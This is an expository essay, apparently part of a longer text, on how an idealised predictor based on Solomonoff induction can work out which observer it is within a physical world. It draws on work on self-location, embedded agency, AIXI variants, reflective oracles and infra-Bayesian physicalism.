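# How an ideal predictor should locate itself among the observers in a physical world

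## Ideal prediction and the question of which observer one is

An ideal predictor is a theoretical reasoner whose only task is to give accurate probabilities for what it will observe next. Two bodies of work that developed mostly separately bear on it. The first is algorithmic information theory, the branch of computer science that measures how short a program can be and still describe a piece of data. Ray Solomonoff, one of its founders, used it in 1964 to define a method of prediction that works, in a precise sense, on any data a computer could generate. The second is the literature on self-location, in which philosophers and cosmologists ask what people should believe about who and when they are, in a world that may hold many others much like them.

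Observers are physical things, so a predictor that knew the complete history of its universe would know what every observer in it ever sees. It could still fail to know what it will see itself, because the history doesn't identify which of those observers is the predictor. Discussions of the problem sometimes call the predictor a superintelligence, which here means only that it has unlimited computation and implies nothing about its goals or its power to act. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) adopts the same idealisation, in which one first works out how to reason with unlimited computation and then looks for practical methods.

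### Predicting a string of bits

The predictor receives its observations as a string of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and before each bit it assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. Many kinds of problems fit this format. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that a question such as whether the next raven will be black is already about how a sequence continues, and they argue that classification and curve-fitting problems can be recast in the same way.

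After each bit, the predictor incurs a logarithmic loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit. A predictor that puts 99% on a 1 loses about 0.015 bits if it is right and 6.64 if it is wrong, and one that puts 100% on the wrong bit has an infinite loss. This rule rewards honest forecasts, since if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% has the lowest average loss. The total loss over a string is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole string, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the ones before.

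To assign the probabilities, Solomonoff first chooses a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. Its programs are also written in bits. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2 to the power minus n, the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

Weights like these could add up to more than 1. There are 2^n strings of length n, so if every string were a program, each length would contribute 1 to the sum. Requiring that no program be the beginning of another prevents this, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) proves. The proof assigns each program the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. An n-bit program gets an interval of length 2^−n. Since no program begins another, the intervals do not overlap, so their total length cannot exceed 1.

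The universal distribution, M, gives a string x the combined weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

To predict, the predictor divides:

P(next bit is a, given x) = M(xa) / M(x)

Solomonoff induction applies this rule to everything observed so far. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than 1, and one may rescale them to sum to 1.

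A real machine has infinitely many programs, but three will show how the rule works. Say that the predictor has seen 0101.

| Program | Length | Output | Starting weight | Share after 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 01010101… | 1/8 | 4/5 |
| B | 4 bits | 00000000… | 1/16 | 0 |
| C | 5 bits | 01011111… | 1/32 | 1/5 |

Program B prints a 0 in second place, where the data have a 1, so the predictor deletes B. A and C survive with weights of 4/32 and 1/32. Dividing each by their total, 5/32, gives shares of 4/5 and 1/5. A prints a 0 next and C prints a 1, so the forecast is 80% for 0 and 20% for 1. The formula gives the same answer, since M(01010) is 4/32 and M(0101) is 5/32, a ratio of 4/5. If the next bit is a 1, the predictor incurs a loss of 2.32 bits, deletes A and predicts only 1s from then on.

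### Convergence, and what it depends on

Suppose that the data come from a computable probability distribution, meaning one for which some program could calculate the probability of any string. Solomonoff's convergence theorem states that the predictor's probabilities then approach the true ones as the data grow, with probability 1. On tosses of a 70% coin the forecasts settle at 70%. On the binary digits of pi they approach certainty about each next digit. (To cover the coin, think of the programs as computing probability distributions, where before each printed a single string. M can take either form.)

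Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the reason for weighted mixtures of predictors in general. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so if the true distribution has weight w in the mixture, the mixture assigns every string at least w times its true probability. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total loss exceeds that of someone who knew the true distribution by at most −log w, however long the string is. For a 3-bit program such as A, this bound is 3 bits. With only three programs, the actual loss on A's endless string is 0.81 bits, but in the full M many other programs hold the rest of the weight, and ruling them out adds to the loss. Each round in which the forecasts differ from the true probabilities adds, on average, to the excess loss. Because the total excess is bounded, these differences must shrink toward zero.

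A ceiling on the predictor's total error is less reassuring when it is high. If the right program is 100 bits long, the predictor can still make fifteen mistakes with 99% confidence, and the theorem puts no limit on how late they can come. Convergence also doesn't mean that the predictor has found the true account of the world. If two programs print the same string forever, no observation can distinguish them, so the ratio of their weights never changes.

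The condition that a program could compute the distribution behind one's data is an assumption about nature. Sterkenburg repeats the statistician Schervish's remark that computability restrictions hamper statisticians but, as far as he knows, not nature. One can rely less on this assumption by comparing the mixture with the individual predictors in it instead of with the true distribution. The bound on excess loss then holds for every string, whatever its source. So even in a world that no program could generate, a mixture over all computable predictors does almost as well in total as any one of them.

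The argument so far assumes a fixed universal machine. Another universal machine has different programs, but the first can run them using an interpreter of some fixed length c. Anything that takes n bits on the second machine therefore takes at most n + c bits on the first. Changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant and raises the upper bound on loss by at most the same constant.

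The choice of machine can matter, although people sometimes take this to mean that it hardly does. In the small example, suppose a new machine gives program C the 3-bit code and program A the 5-bit one. The data are still 0101, but the forecast is now 80% for 1. Sterkenburg points out that for two machines fixed in advance, the difference in a string's complexity per bit shrinks to zero as the string grows, but that for a string fixed in advance, one can choose two machines that make the difference as large as one likes. The choice of machine can therefore decide the outcome when an argument depends on a few bits and no further data will arrive to correct it.

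### The diagonal argument and Occam's razor

No program can compute M. Computing M(x) exactly would require knowing which programs print x, and no general method can distinguish a program that will never print x from one that has not printed it yet. We can approach the value from below by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each once it has printed x, but we never learn how much weight remains to be added.

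The difficulty extends beyond Solomonoff's definition, because no predictor can be both computable and reliable on all computable sequences. Sterkenburg traces this result to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. Yet the predictor loses at least one bit on every round, so it never converges on the sequence, while the program that generates the sequence loses nothing.

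Solomonoff's approach, in the rigorous form that Leonid Levin gave it, relaxes the demand. It admits every distribution that one can approach from below, and this larger class contains a member, M, that dominates all the rest. Sterkenburg objects that the relaxation secures M but not its predictions. A prediction is a ratio, M(xa)/M(x), which may rise or fall while the approximations to both numbers are still increasing. He proves by a second construction that one cannot approach the predictions from below either. The construction writes 1s until the predictor gives more than 50% to another 1, then writes a 0, and repeats this forever. If one could approach the predictions from below, a program could carry out this procedure, and the predictor would fail to converge on a computable sequence. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

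That conclusion is a problem for anyone who hopes to build the predictor or to draw practical advice from approximations to it. Sterkenburg notes that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of machine and some limit on running time. The conclusion is less of a problem for the ideal predictor, because Putnam's construction has to run the predictor as a program, and a predictor without limits on computation is by stipulation not a program.

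Sterkenburg also doubts the link between M and Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations. M appears to formalise the razor because it gives shorter programs more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a large part of M's appeal, and hold that the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference is now arguably solved. Sterkenburg replies that the apparent preference for simplicity depends on how one writes the definition. One can define the same class of universal distributions as weighted mixtures, with any computable positive weights, without mentioning program length. The predictions converge because M dominates every rival in its class, however one defines it. Simplicity is also relative to a code, since any predictor favours strings that are short in some code.

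This seems right about convergence. The predictions eventually match those of the true program even if it is long and has a tiny weight, so the theorem gives no reason to think that short programs are more likely to be true. Before then, the weights set the bound on total error and determine the forecast when several hypotheses fit all the data so far. In such cases, the preference for short programs is an assumption that needs a separate argument.

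### Bob and Sally

So far, we have taken the string as given. The definition of M mentions neither a world nor the predictor's place in it. We now start instead with a world that the predictor knows completely.

Bob and Sally sit in separate rooms, each in front of a blank screen. At noon, Bob's screen will turn red and Sally's will turn blue. The predictor is one of the two, and it knows the whole history of their world, past and future, so it knows that Bob will see red and Sally will see blue. But it knows "I will see red" only if it also knows that it is Bob. The history does not contain that fact, because it would be the same whether the predictor was Bob or Sally.

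In ordinary life, people learn the extra fact so easily that they don't notice it. Bob remembers his name, looks down at his hands and finds the part of the history that concerns him. But if Bob and Sally have exactly the same memories and the same view of the same blank screen until noon, no amount of computation before then will supply the missing fact, because it only yields more facts about Bob and Sally, and the predictor already has all of those.

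"I will see red" has no obvious translation into a plain statement about the world. "Someone will see red" is true for Bob and Sally alike, and "everyone will see red" is false for both, so neither sentence helps them work out which one they are. The essay *0th person and 1st person logic* makes the point with robots. A robot's statement that its own sensor sees red has no truth value until one specifies whose sensor it is, and the robot may be unable to do so, since nothing guarantees that its readings are unique.

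The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known version of the case, which Ball quotes in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*. Two gods know exactly which world they inhabit, and so know every proposition that is true of it. One lives on top of the tallest mountain and the other on top of the coldest. Lewis could still imagine that neither knows which of the two he is. They lack a self-locating belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* defines as a belief about one's own position or situation in the world, as opposed to a belief about how the world is in itself.

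Not everyone accepts that the gods knew everything about their world. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a rival account, Robert Stalnaker's, on which a full description of a world must record which individual has which qualities, as well as the qualities themselves. It does this by including each individual's "haecceity", its bare identity as this thing and no other. Someone who knows such a description, and who knows without investigation which haecceity is their own, will know who they are. For a predictor, this mostly moves the problem, because a simulation of Bob and Sally's world provides positions, colours and brain states but no haecceities. A predictor with only the simulation to go on still can't tell which observer it is.

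Lewis's own device, the centred world, is more convenient here. It is a possible world together with a marked observer and a marked time. Bob and Sally's history is one world, but it gives rise to at least two centred worlds, one with the mark on Bob just before noon and one with the mark on Sally. The predictor learns how the world is by ruling out worlds, and learns who it is by ruling out centres within a world. *Against Self-Location* (2024) gives an example of ignorance only about who one is, in which someone copies a person and gives one copy blue hair and the other green. Before either looks in a mirror, each can divide its belief between two centred worlds within the same possible world. The uncertainty is purely self-locating only if everything that an outsider could use to tell the copies apart is already settled. The only open question is then which copy one is, and it can be asked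 only in the first person.

The mark must include a time because observers change. An observer-moment is an observer at one time, with whatever it then perceives and remembers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term for a brief segment of an observer's life. Azhar and colleagues prefer the observer at an exact instant, which they call an observer-instant. They count any physical thing that can record information and use it as an observer.

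### First-person and third-person probability

The two kinds of ignorance correspond to two kinds of probability. A third-person probability is the probability that the world as a whole is a certain way, which someone outside the world might assign. A first-person probability is the probability that I, the observer making the prediction, will observe something. Azhar and colleagues take the terms from the physicists Mark Srednicki and James Hartle, whose *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009) applied them to cosmology. A quantum theory of the universe yields third-person probabilities, and Srednicki and Hartle held that deriving probabilities for our own observations from these requires a further assumption.

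Suppose a theory gives 90% to the world in which Bob sees red and Sally sees blue, and 10% to a world in which both see blue. The third-person probability that Bob sees red is 90%, and so is the probability that somebody does. The first-person probability of red is the total probability of the centred worlds whose marked observer sees red. The theory alone allows any value from 0 to 90%, and the further assumption determines which one the predictor should use. A predictor that is sure it is Bob should use 90%, while one that divides the first world's probability evenly between Bob and Sally should use 45%. Researchers disagree about how to divide a world's probability among its observers, and some would also revise the 90% when one world holds more observers than the other.

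The choice matters to science because experimenters test theories by what they themselves observe. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising belief in a theory, uses the probability of the data if the theory is true, and Azhar and colleagues stress that this must be a first-person probability. Their example is string theory, which may allow a vast universe whose regions have different kinds of vacuum and so different effective laws. Many kinds of vacuum could fit all our measurements so far but give different results in the next experiment. The theory's prediction for that experiment then depends on which of those regions we are likely to be in.

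Two people in the same world may reasonably give different first-person probabilities for the same thing. Azhar and colleagues borrow an example from the cosmologists Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin. A universe has equal numbers of large and small civilisations, each with exactly one astronomer, and nobody can tell how big their own civilisation is. An astronomer should assign probability 1/2 to living in a large civilisation. An ordinary citizen should assign more than 1/2, because most ordinary citizens live in large civilisations. The example assumes that observers should be counted equally, which is disputed, but it shows that a first-person probability is tied to a particular observer and what that observer knows in a way that a third-person probability is not.

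Solomonoff induction works on the predictor's own data, so M(xa)/M(x) is already a first-person probability, and the predictor never has to ask who it is. But the programs may still have to identify the observer. One way to print Bob's data is to simulate the world he shares with Sally, and a program that does this must also contain instructions for finding Bob in the simulation and a bridge hypothesis, which is a rule that matches physical events in the simulated world to Bob's data. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2010) compares a theory of the universe that lacks such instructions to a perfect map held by someone who does not know where they are.

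## Predictors that are part of the world they predict

Solomonoff's method separates the predictor from everything else. A program prints bits, and the predictor forecasts each bit before reading it. The bits are their only interaction, so the program can't access the forecasts, damage the predictor or tamper with its memory. Bensinger (2020), in *Naturalized Induction*, calls such predictors Cartesian because they assume a strict boundary between themselves and their surroundings, much as Descartes separated mind from matter. Naturalized induction is the open problem of finding a method for a predictor that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as physical things in the world it is reasoning about.

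*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she reasons about and is made of the same materials as the rest of it. She is smaller than her world, so she can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it.

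Solomonoff's predictor resembles Alexei. Bob, waiting in front of his blank screen, is in Emmy's position because his eyes, his memory and whatever he uses to make forecasts are all part of the same history as the screen.

### Weighing the bridge together with the physics

A predictor inside a world needs a way to compare the things in its model with the things in its data. Bensinger explains this with an imaginary predictor called Cai, which sees four patches at a time, each cyan, yellow or magenta. So far Cai has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and its task is to predict the next four patches.

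Cai supposes that it lives on a three-by-three grid of tiles, each white, grey or black. The tiles change by fixed rules, and each tile affects only the tiles that share an edge with it. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the centre, so it can sense four neighbours. It guesses that its four patches report on the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order.

The model describes tiles and the data are colours, so Cai also needs a bridge hypothesis to connect them. A simple one is that black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. The data then translate as follows.

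| Data | South | West | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYYM | black | white | white | grey |
| CYYY | black | white | white | white |
| CYCM | black | white | black | grey |
| CYYY | black | white | white | white |

Hypothesis A combines this bridge with rules complicated enough to make the northern and eastern tiles change as they do. Hypothesis B uses a more complicated bridge, which allows its rules to be much simpler. Both fit everything Cai has seen, but they make different predictions about what comes next.

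Cai has to weigh the physics and the bridge together. Suppose A needs 12 bits for its physics and 3 for its bridge, while B needs 5 and 8. Physics alone would give B 128 times the weight of A, while bridges alone would give A 32 times the weight of B. In total, A needs 15 bits and B needs 13, so B should get four times the weight of A.

Leaving out either part leads to absurd results. If complicated bridges carried no penalty, Cai could decide that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of the apricot's atoms to some elaborate experience. If only the bridge's complexity counted, Cai would decide that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations, because the bridge would then be trivial.

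Cai's model is also too small to contain Cai. A tile with three possible states can't carry out Cai's reasoning, so either Cai thinks somewhere outside the grid, or the world contains much more than Cai supposes. In the second case, Cai needs a further bridge between its data and its own hardware. A computer that looked at itself under a microscope might find transistors at positive and negative voltages, but it would still need a hypothesis about which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its data. Its designers could build in a fixed answer, but they are not certain of the physics themselves and the hardware may change, so the answer could be wrong and the predictor would be unable to correct it.

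### Soares's three questions

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, breaks Solomonoff's problem into three choices and asks what should replace each when the predictor is inside its world. Solomonoff takes the possible worlds to be all programs that print bits, measures success by logarithmic loss, and uses a prior (the weighting of worlds before any data arrive) of 2 to the power of minus program length.

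It is unclear which worlds a predictor should be tested on. Most programs contain no predictor, so it would be odd to test one on them. One could restrict the test to worlds that contain the algorithm, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain an algorithm. A world with a computer running the algorithm's code presumably qualifies. It is less clear that a world qualifies if something in it reaches the same answers by a shortcut, or if the motions of a cloud of gas match the algorithm's steps under a contrived enough interpretation. Soares adds that the set must include the real world, which may not be a program. The Standard Model of particle physics seems to be computable to any finite precision, but the world once looked Newtonian, and a predictor should be able to handle another surprise that large.

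Scoring a physical predictor is also harder, because it can change what it has to predict. Soares asks whether the predictor should get credit for building new sensors, or for making its surroundings more predictable. A robot that shut itself in a dark room would have a very low logarithmic loss but learn almost nothing.

Even a predictor that only issues forecasts can have this problem if something in the world responds to them. Suppose someone wires Bob's screen to show, each minute, whichever colour he thought less likely. This is a physical version of Putnam's construction. Bob loses at least one bit a minute whatever method he uses, and his best forecast is 50% for each colour. If the screen instead shows whichever colour he thought more likely, he will be right whether he is certain of red or certain of blue. Logarithmic loss gives him no reason to prefer either forecast.

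The third choice is the prior. Soares expects that simpler worlds should still get more weight, but if the possible worlds are no longer just programs, someone has to define how to measure their simplicity. He suggests that a good answer to all this would also clarify how a reasoner's own existence should affect its beliefs.

### An inductor that rules itself out

A real predictor has limited time, but Soares argues that restricting it to worlds of a reasonable size doesn't help much. Suppose an inductor considers only programs shorter than l bits and runs each of them for at most t steps between one observation and the next. Running these programs and combining their results into a forecast takes more than t steps. Any world that contains the inductor has to carry out the inductor's steps, so that world also takes more than t steps per observation. The inductor has therefore left out every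 world that it could be in, and would, in Soares's words, "assign zero probability to its own existence".

Raising the limit t doesn't solve the problem, because the inductor's own running time rises with it. If a million programs qualify and t is 1,000, the inductor may need a billion steps for each forecast. Setting t to a billion allows worlds of that size, but the inductor may then need a million billion steps. Evidence can't bring back the excluded hypotheses either, because updating only multiplies each hypothesis's weight, and a weight of zero stays at zero.

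The difficulty remains, in another form, when computation is unlimited. Solomonoff's predictor includes every program among its hypotheses, however slow. But no program can compute M, so no program can exactly simulate a world that contains a device computing M. The predictor's hypotheses therefore also leave out every world that contains the predictor itself.

An inductor that assigns zero probability to its own existence may still forecast well. If its data are a record of sunrises, some short, fast program will print the same record without simulating the inductor. Assigning itself zero probability becomes a serious problem when the data depend on what the inductor does.

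### When the mixture supplies its own bridge

The sunrise case suggests a more general reply, that nobody needs to give the ideal predictor a separate set of bridge hypotheses. The predictor only has to forecast its data, and Solomonoff's mixture already contains programs that simulate a world and read out one observer's data, as in Bob's case. Both of Cai's hypotheses are in the mixture as programs that print colours, and each program's length counts both its physics and its bridge.

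*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) considers a version of this reply based on how much loss a bridge adds. The bound on excess loss implies that a thousand-bit bridge adds at most about a thousand bits to the predictor's total lifetime loss.

The reply is correct as long as some program could generate the data. The convergence theorem is about strings, so it applies whether the string comes from outside the world or from another part of the same machine. The predictor may still be unsure which extraction program is right, but this is ordinary uncertainty, which the weights already cover.

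One of Kosoy and Appel's answers is that practical learners have no such bound. An agent guessing an n-digit password by trial and error may need a number of attempts exponential in n, although the password takes only a few bits per digit to write down. This matters for building learners, but it doesn't apply to an ideal predictor that only makes forecasts.

Another of their answers does apply to the ideal case. "All the camera's pixels go black" is a short description in terms of the data but a very long one in terms of atoms. A program that predicts normally until the pixels go black, and then outputs something bizarre, is therefore not much longer than the normal program. As a result, the predictor will be uncertain about what happens after someone covers the camera, even though covering it doesn't change the laws of physics. Kosoy and Appel expect this uncertainty to be large. However,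 if the exception adds 20 bits, the bizarre program gets about a millionth of the weight of the normal one. Any single exception therefore has little effect, and the worry is justified only if there are a great many exceptions or if a mistake would be very harmful.

The reply fails when the world can affect the predictor other than through its data. An anvil that falls on the predictor may change how it computes as well as what it sees. The mixture can handle a change in what the predictor sees, since it includes programs whose output turns to noise on impact. But each forecast is the ratio M(xa)/M(x), which is correct only if x is a true record of past observations and the device continues to compute M. A blow that rewrites the memory or bends the circuits will make the device output some other number. No hypothesis in the mixture covers this, because the hypotheses describe only the data,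 not what the predictor does with them.

The anvil may also end the data altogether, and M leaves some probability for this. Suppose that after x, it gives 50% to a 0 and 20% to a 1, while programs that print nothing further hold the other 30%. Rescaling turns the first two figures into 71% and 29%, which are the right forecasts if another bit is on its way. A predictor whose only aim is to do well on the bits that arrive can safely rescale, because it incurs no loss once it is dead. But if we ask it whether it will observe anything tomorrow, the answer depends on the 30%, which is poorly supported. Until the anvil lands, programs that stop at that moment fit the data exactly as well as programs that print zeros or noise from then on, and if the data do stop, the predictor will never observe it. Only the programs' lengths on the chosen machine distinguish them.

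The remaining failure, which is Emmy's, is that a limited predictor is too small to accurately simulate a world that contains it. An ideal predictor can run any program, but if something in the world responds to its forecasts, its data may not come from any program. If Solomonoff's predictor watches the screen that always shows the less likely colour, M gives each new bit a probability of at most 1/2, so after n bits M(x) is at most 2^−n. By the same bound on excess loss, a computable predictor with weight w can beat coin-tossing on this string by at most log 1/w bits, however long the string becomes. No program can therefore distinguish the string from a random one, but a bystander who can see the forecasts will predict every bit correctly.

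Kosoy and Appel point out an obstacle to relying on the mixture to contain the right method for embedded predictors and learn to use it, at least if that method is the one they propose. A physical predictor of their kind finds itself in the world by looking for its own source code. A program that imitated its forecasts would have to include that code, and the longer the code, the less weight the mixture gives the program. If no program can compute the predictor, it has no source code to include.

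### Putting the predictor's own outputs in the data

The bystander succeeds because they can see the forecasts, so an obvious remedy is to add the predictor's outputs to its data. The formal work on this idea mostly concerns agents that act. The standard ideal agent is Hutter's AIXI, which uses a Solomonoff-style mixture to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its history alternates between actions and percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward. AIXI's hypotheses assign probabilities only to the percepts, given the actions.

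Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's distribution to the whole alternating string. If h is the history so far and a is the action just taken, then

P(next percept is e) = M(hae) / M(ha)

The formula changes how the agent learns. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight if it gave a high probability to the actions the agent took, whereas in AIXI the agent's actions never count for or against a hypothesis.

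Wyeth and Hutter test this in a very simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the preceding action. They show that for some sequences of actions, the probability the joint mixture assigns to the correct percept falls below some fixed level less than 1 infinitely often, and its total loss grows without limit. AIXI's mixture has a bounded total loss in the same environment, because one of its hypotheses is a short program that copies the action, whatever the action is.

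No program could generate the sequences that cause the failure. Wyeth and Hutter consider them because joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its history comes from a process outside the mixture. They could find no useful guarantee about what that process will do, so they assume the worst case. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

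They also prove that if the joint mixture's probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled to add up to 1, it learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions, provided that the percepts never stop. Together, the two results show that the original mixture's mistake is to keep setting aside probability for the string to end, not to come to expect the wrong percept. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling also works in environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

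Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, try to remove the cause of the trouble, which is that the agent's hypotheses don't cover its own behaviour. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe", which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent predicts with a weighted mixture of universes, ρ, and updates the weights using both its actions and its percepts. If ρ gives positive weight to the actual universe (the "grain of truth" condition), the agent's forecasts of the whole future converge on the true probabilities.

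This condition is hard to meet because the actual universe contains an agent that uses ρ. If the agent's behaviour isn't in the mixture, one can add it, but this changes ρ, which changes the agent's behaviour, which may again be missing from the mixture. The set of universes needs to already contain the agents who reason with that same set.

The solution uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. An earlier type, the reflective oracle, answers questions about the probability that a machine will print a 1, even when the machine can consult the oracle. It can handle Putnam's construction because it may answer at random. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether its own chance of printing a 1 is above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes would make the chance 0 and a definite no would make it 1, so either answer would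 be false. If the oracle instead says yes half the time, the chance is exactly 1/2, and the definition permits either answer at that threshold.

Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to embedded agents and also define an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. A machine can query it on whether ρ gives more than a certain probability to the next bit, where ρ is itself a mixture over machines that can make such queries. They prove that a consistent inductor of this kind exists. It leaves out the probability belonging to machines that never print another bit, which a reflective oracle may assign arbitrarily to 0 or 1. But it requires all agents to share one prior and limits how many times each can query the inductor per action, so an agent can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

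A single mixture covers both the agent and its surroundings, so the agent can use its own behaviour as evidence about others. A universe in which two robots run the same program takes fewer bits to describe than one in which they run unrelated programs, so the mixture gives it more prior weight. Each robot can then predict the other partly by observing itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always creates some dependence of this kind between an agent and its environment.

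This is a real advance on the problem of self-exclusion, but only for predictors with access to an oracle. Wyeth and Hutter view the earlier work on reflective oracles favorably, partly because some of these oracles are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right values. But the framework still treats the bridge as Solomonoff did. Each universe in the mixture generates the actions and percepts of one particular agent. If a program does this by simulating a world with many agents, it must also contain instructions for picking out that agent.

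### Which computations does the world run?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism departs more fully from the Cartesian picture. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a theory for learners that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges a plan by its worst expected result over the set. The set can express having no opinion about something, which differs from giving it a probability of 50%.

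In Kosoy and Appel's version, a hypothesis is about both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. A limited reasoner can't run every program, so it can reasonably be uncertain about the outputs. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), where x is a physical state and y assigns an output to every program under consideration.

The central definition, the bridge transform, adds a third item to each pair, a set α of output assignments that includes y. The set contains every assignment compatible with the facts about computations that the physical world has registered. The world is running a program if all the assignments in α agree on its output, and isn't running it if α contains every possible output for it, whatever the other programs output.

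A distribution over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the bridge transform exactly when it passes a test for every rule s that replaces one assignment with another. The test changes every y to s(y), discards the probability wherever s(y) is not in α, and then ignores α. The result must be a distribution that the original hypothesis allows. Discarding is permitted because the sets include distributions that add up to less than 1. The idea is that if the world isn't running a program, one can change the program's output freely without contradicting the hypothesis.

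In a simple example, a hypothesis describes a lamp and a single program that outputs 0 or 1. The hypothesis doesn't constrain the output, but under it the lamp is on with probability 90% if the output is 1 and 30% if it is 0. Whatever the output, the lamp has at least a 30% chance of being on and at least a 10% chance of being off, so the two distributions overlap by 40%. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest probability the bridge transform gives to the world not running the program. The overlap would be 100% if the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, and zero if the lamp always revealed the output.

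This fails with ordinary probabilities. Suppose the hypothesis is a single distribution that gives each output 50%, and the lamp has no connection with the program. We would like to conclude that the world may not be running the program. Let m be the probability that α contains both outputs. Now change every output to 0. The probability that survives is the probability that α contains 0, and it can't exceed 50%, because the hypothesis gives an output of 0 only 50%. By the same argument, α contains 1 with probability at most 50%. The two probabilities therefore add up to at most 1. But their sum is 1 + m, because cases in which α contains both outputs count twice, so m is zero and the world is certainly running the program. The same argument works for any number of programs, so an ordinary probability distribution always implies that the world runs all of them.

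A comment on Kosoy and Appel's essay uses 2 + 2 as an example. The answer to whether the universe is computing this sum is always yes, because no state of the universe is compatible with any other result. The question is meaningful only if one is uncertain about the output in a way that a single probability distribution can't express.

With the bridge transform, an agent locates itself in a world by working out which inputs the world runs the agent's source code on. It needs no separate rule linking atoms to pixels. The towel is no longer a special event, since a law of physics that made an exception for it would be extremely complicated. The agent's existence also needs explaining, because a hypothesis may contain zero, one or many copies of the agent.

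One odd consequence of the theory, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, is that an agent's preferences can never treat additional computation as making things worse. This is because, under their definition, the world definitely runs some programs but might always be running others too, in small-scale details that the hypothesis leaves out. A selfish agent must therefore regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and can never regard an extra copy of itself as bad. People don't seem to have such preferences, since they can imagine worlds worse than nothing.

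*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes this restriction by changing the definition. The new version starts from the members of the bridge transform that commit the world to running as few computations as possible. Suppose there is one program with two possible outputs, and only one possible physical state. If the hypothesis leaves the output open, the old transform allows both that the world is running the program and that it isn't, while the new one implies that it isn't. But making a hypothesis more specific can now introduce possibilities that the vaguer one excluded. The theory also still lacks results showing that such agents learn, which the essay calls the biggest remaining gap.

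Even with those results, a predictor would still need a probability for "I will see red", which a physicalist hypothesis doesn't contain. Bob and Sally run the same program on the same input until noon. After noon, that program runs once on red and once on blue, and a physicalist hypothesis can represent both facts with certainty. The agents in this theory choose actions, and their preferences determine how much each copy counts. In the original version, a selfish agent cares only about its best-off copy. Kosoy and Appel themselves suggest that, from a Cartesian point of view, a physicalist hypothesis may need an extra theory to predict which of several copies' experiences will be one's own.

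## Describing the world and then finding the observer in it

Hutter builds such an extra theory into the description of the world. A complete theory, in this sense, is a pair of programs, (q, s). The program q generates a whole universe as one long string, u, which one can imagine as the data file of an extremely sharp film of everything from the big bang onwards. The extraction program s reads u and prints the data of one observer, o. If UTM is the universal Turing machine, then

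u = UTM(q)

o = UTM(s, u)

Hutter uses a video camera as the observer to avoid disputes about human perception. People then only have to agree on whether two strings of bits are the same.

A pair is a candidate if o starts with everything the observer has recorded so far. The predictor chooses the candidate with the smallest total, Length(q) + Length(s), and keeps running both programs to produce a forecast. *Realism about the external world* (2026), which defends a rival view, calls the general approach the "standard methodology", in which you determine where and what you are in the world, then deduce what happens to you. Hutter's rule adds a measure of how much information the first step requires.

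### A short program that contains everything

Without s, the rule would select the shortest program whose output contains our data somewhere, and some programs of that kind are tiny and useless. Champernowne's number is the string one gets by writing the counting numbers one after another. In binary, with spaces added to make it readable, it begins

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 1000 …

A program that only counts will eventually print every finite string. If a finite string can record the history of our universe, the program will print that record and every other record of the same length, including those that match ours until tonight and differ completely tomorrow.

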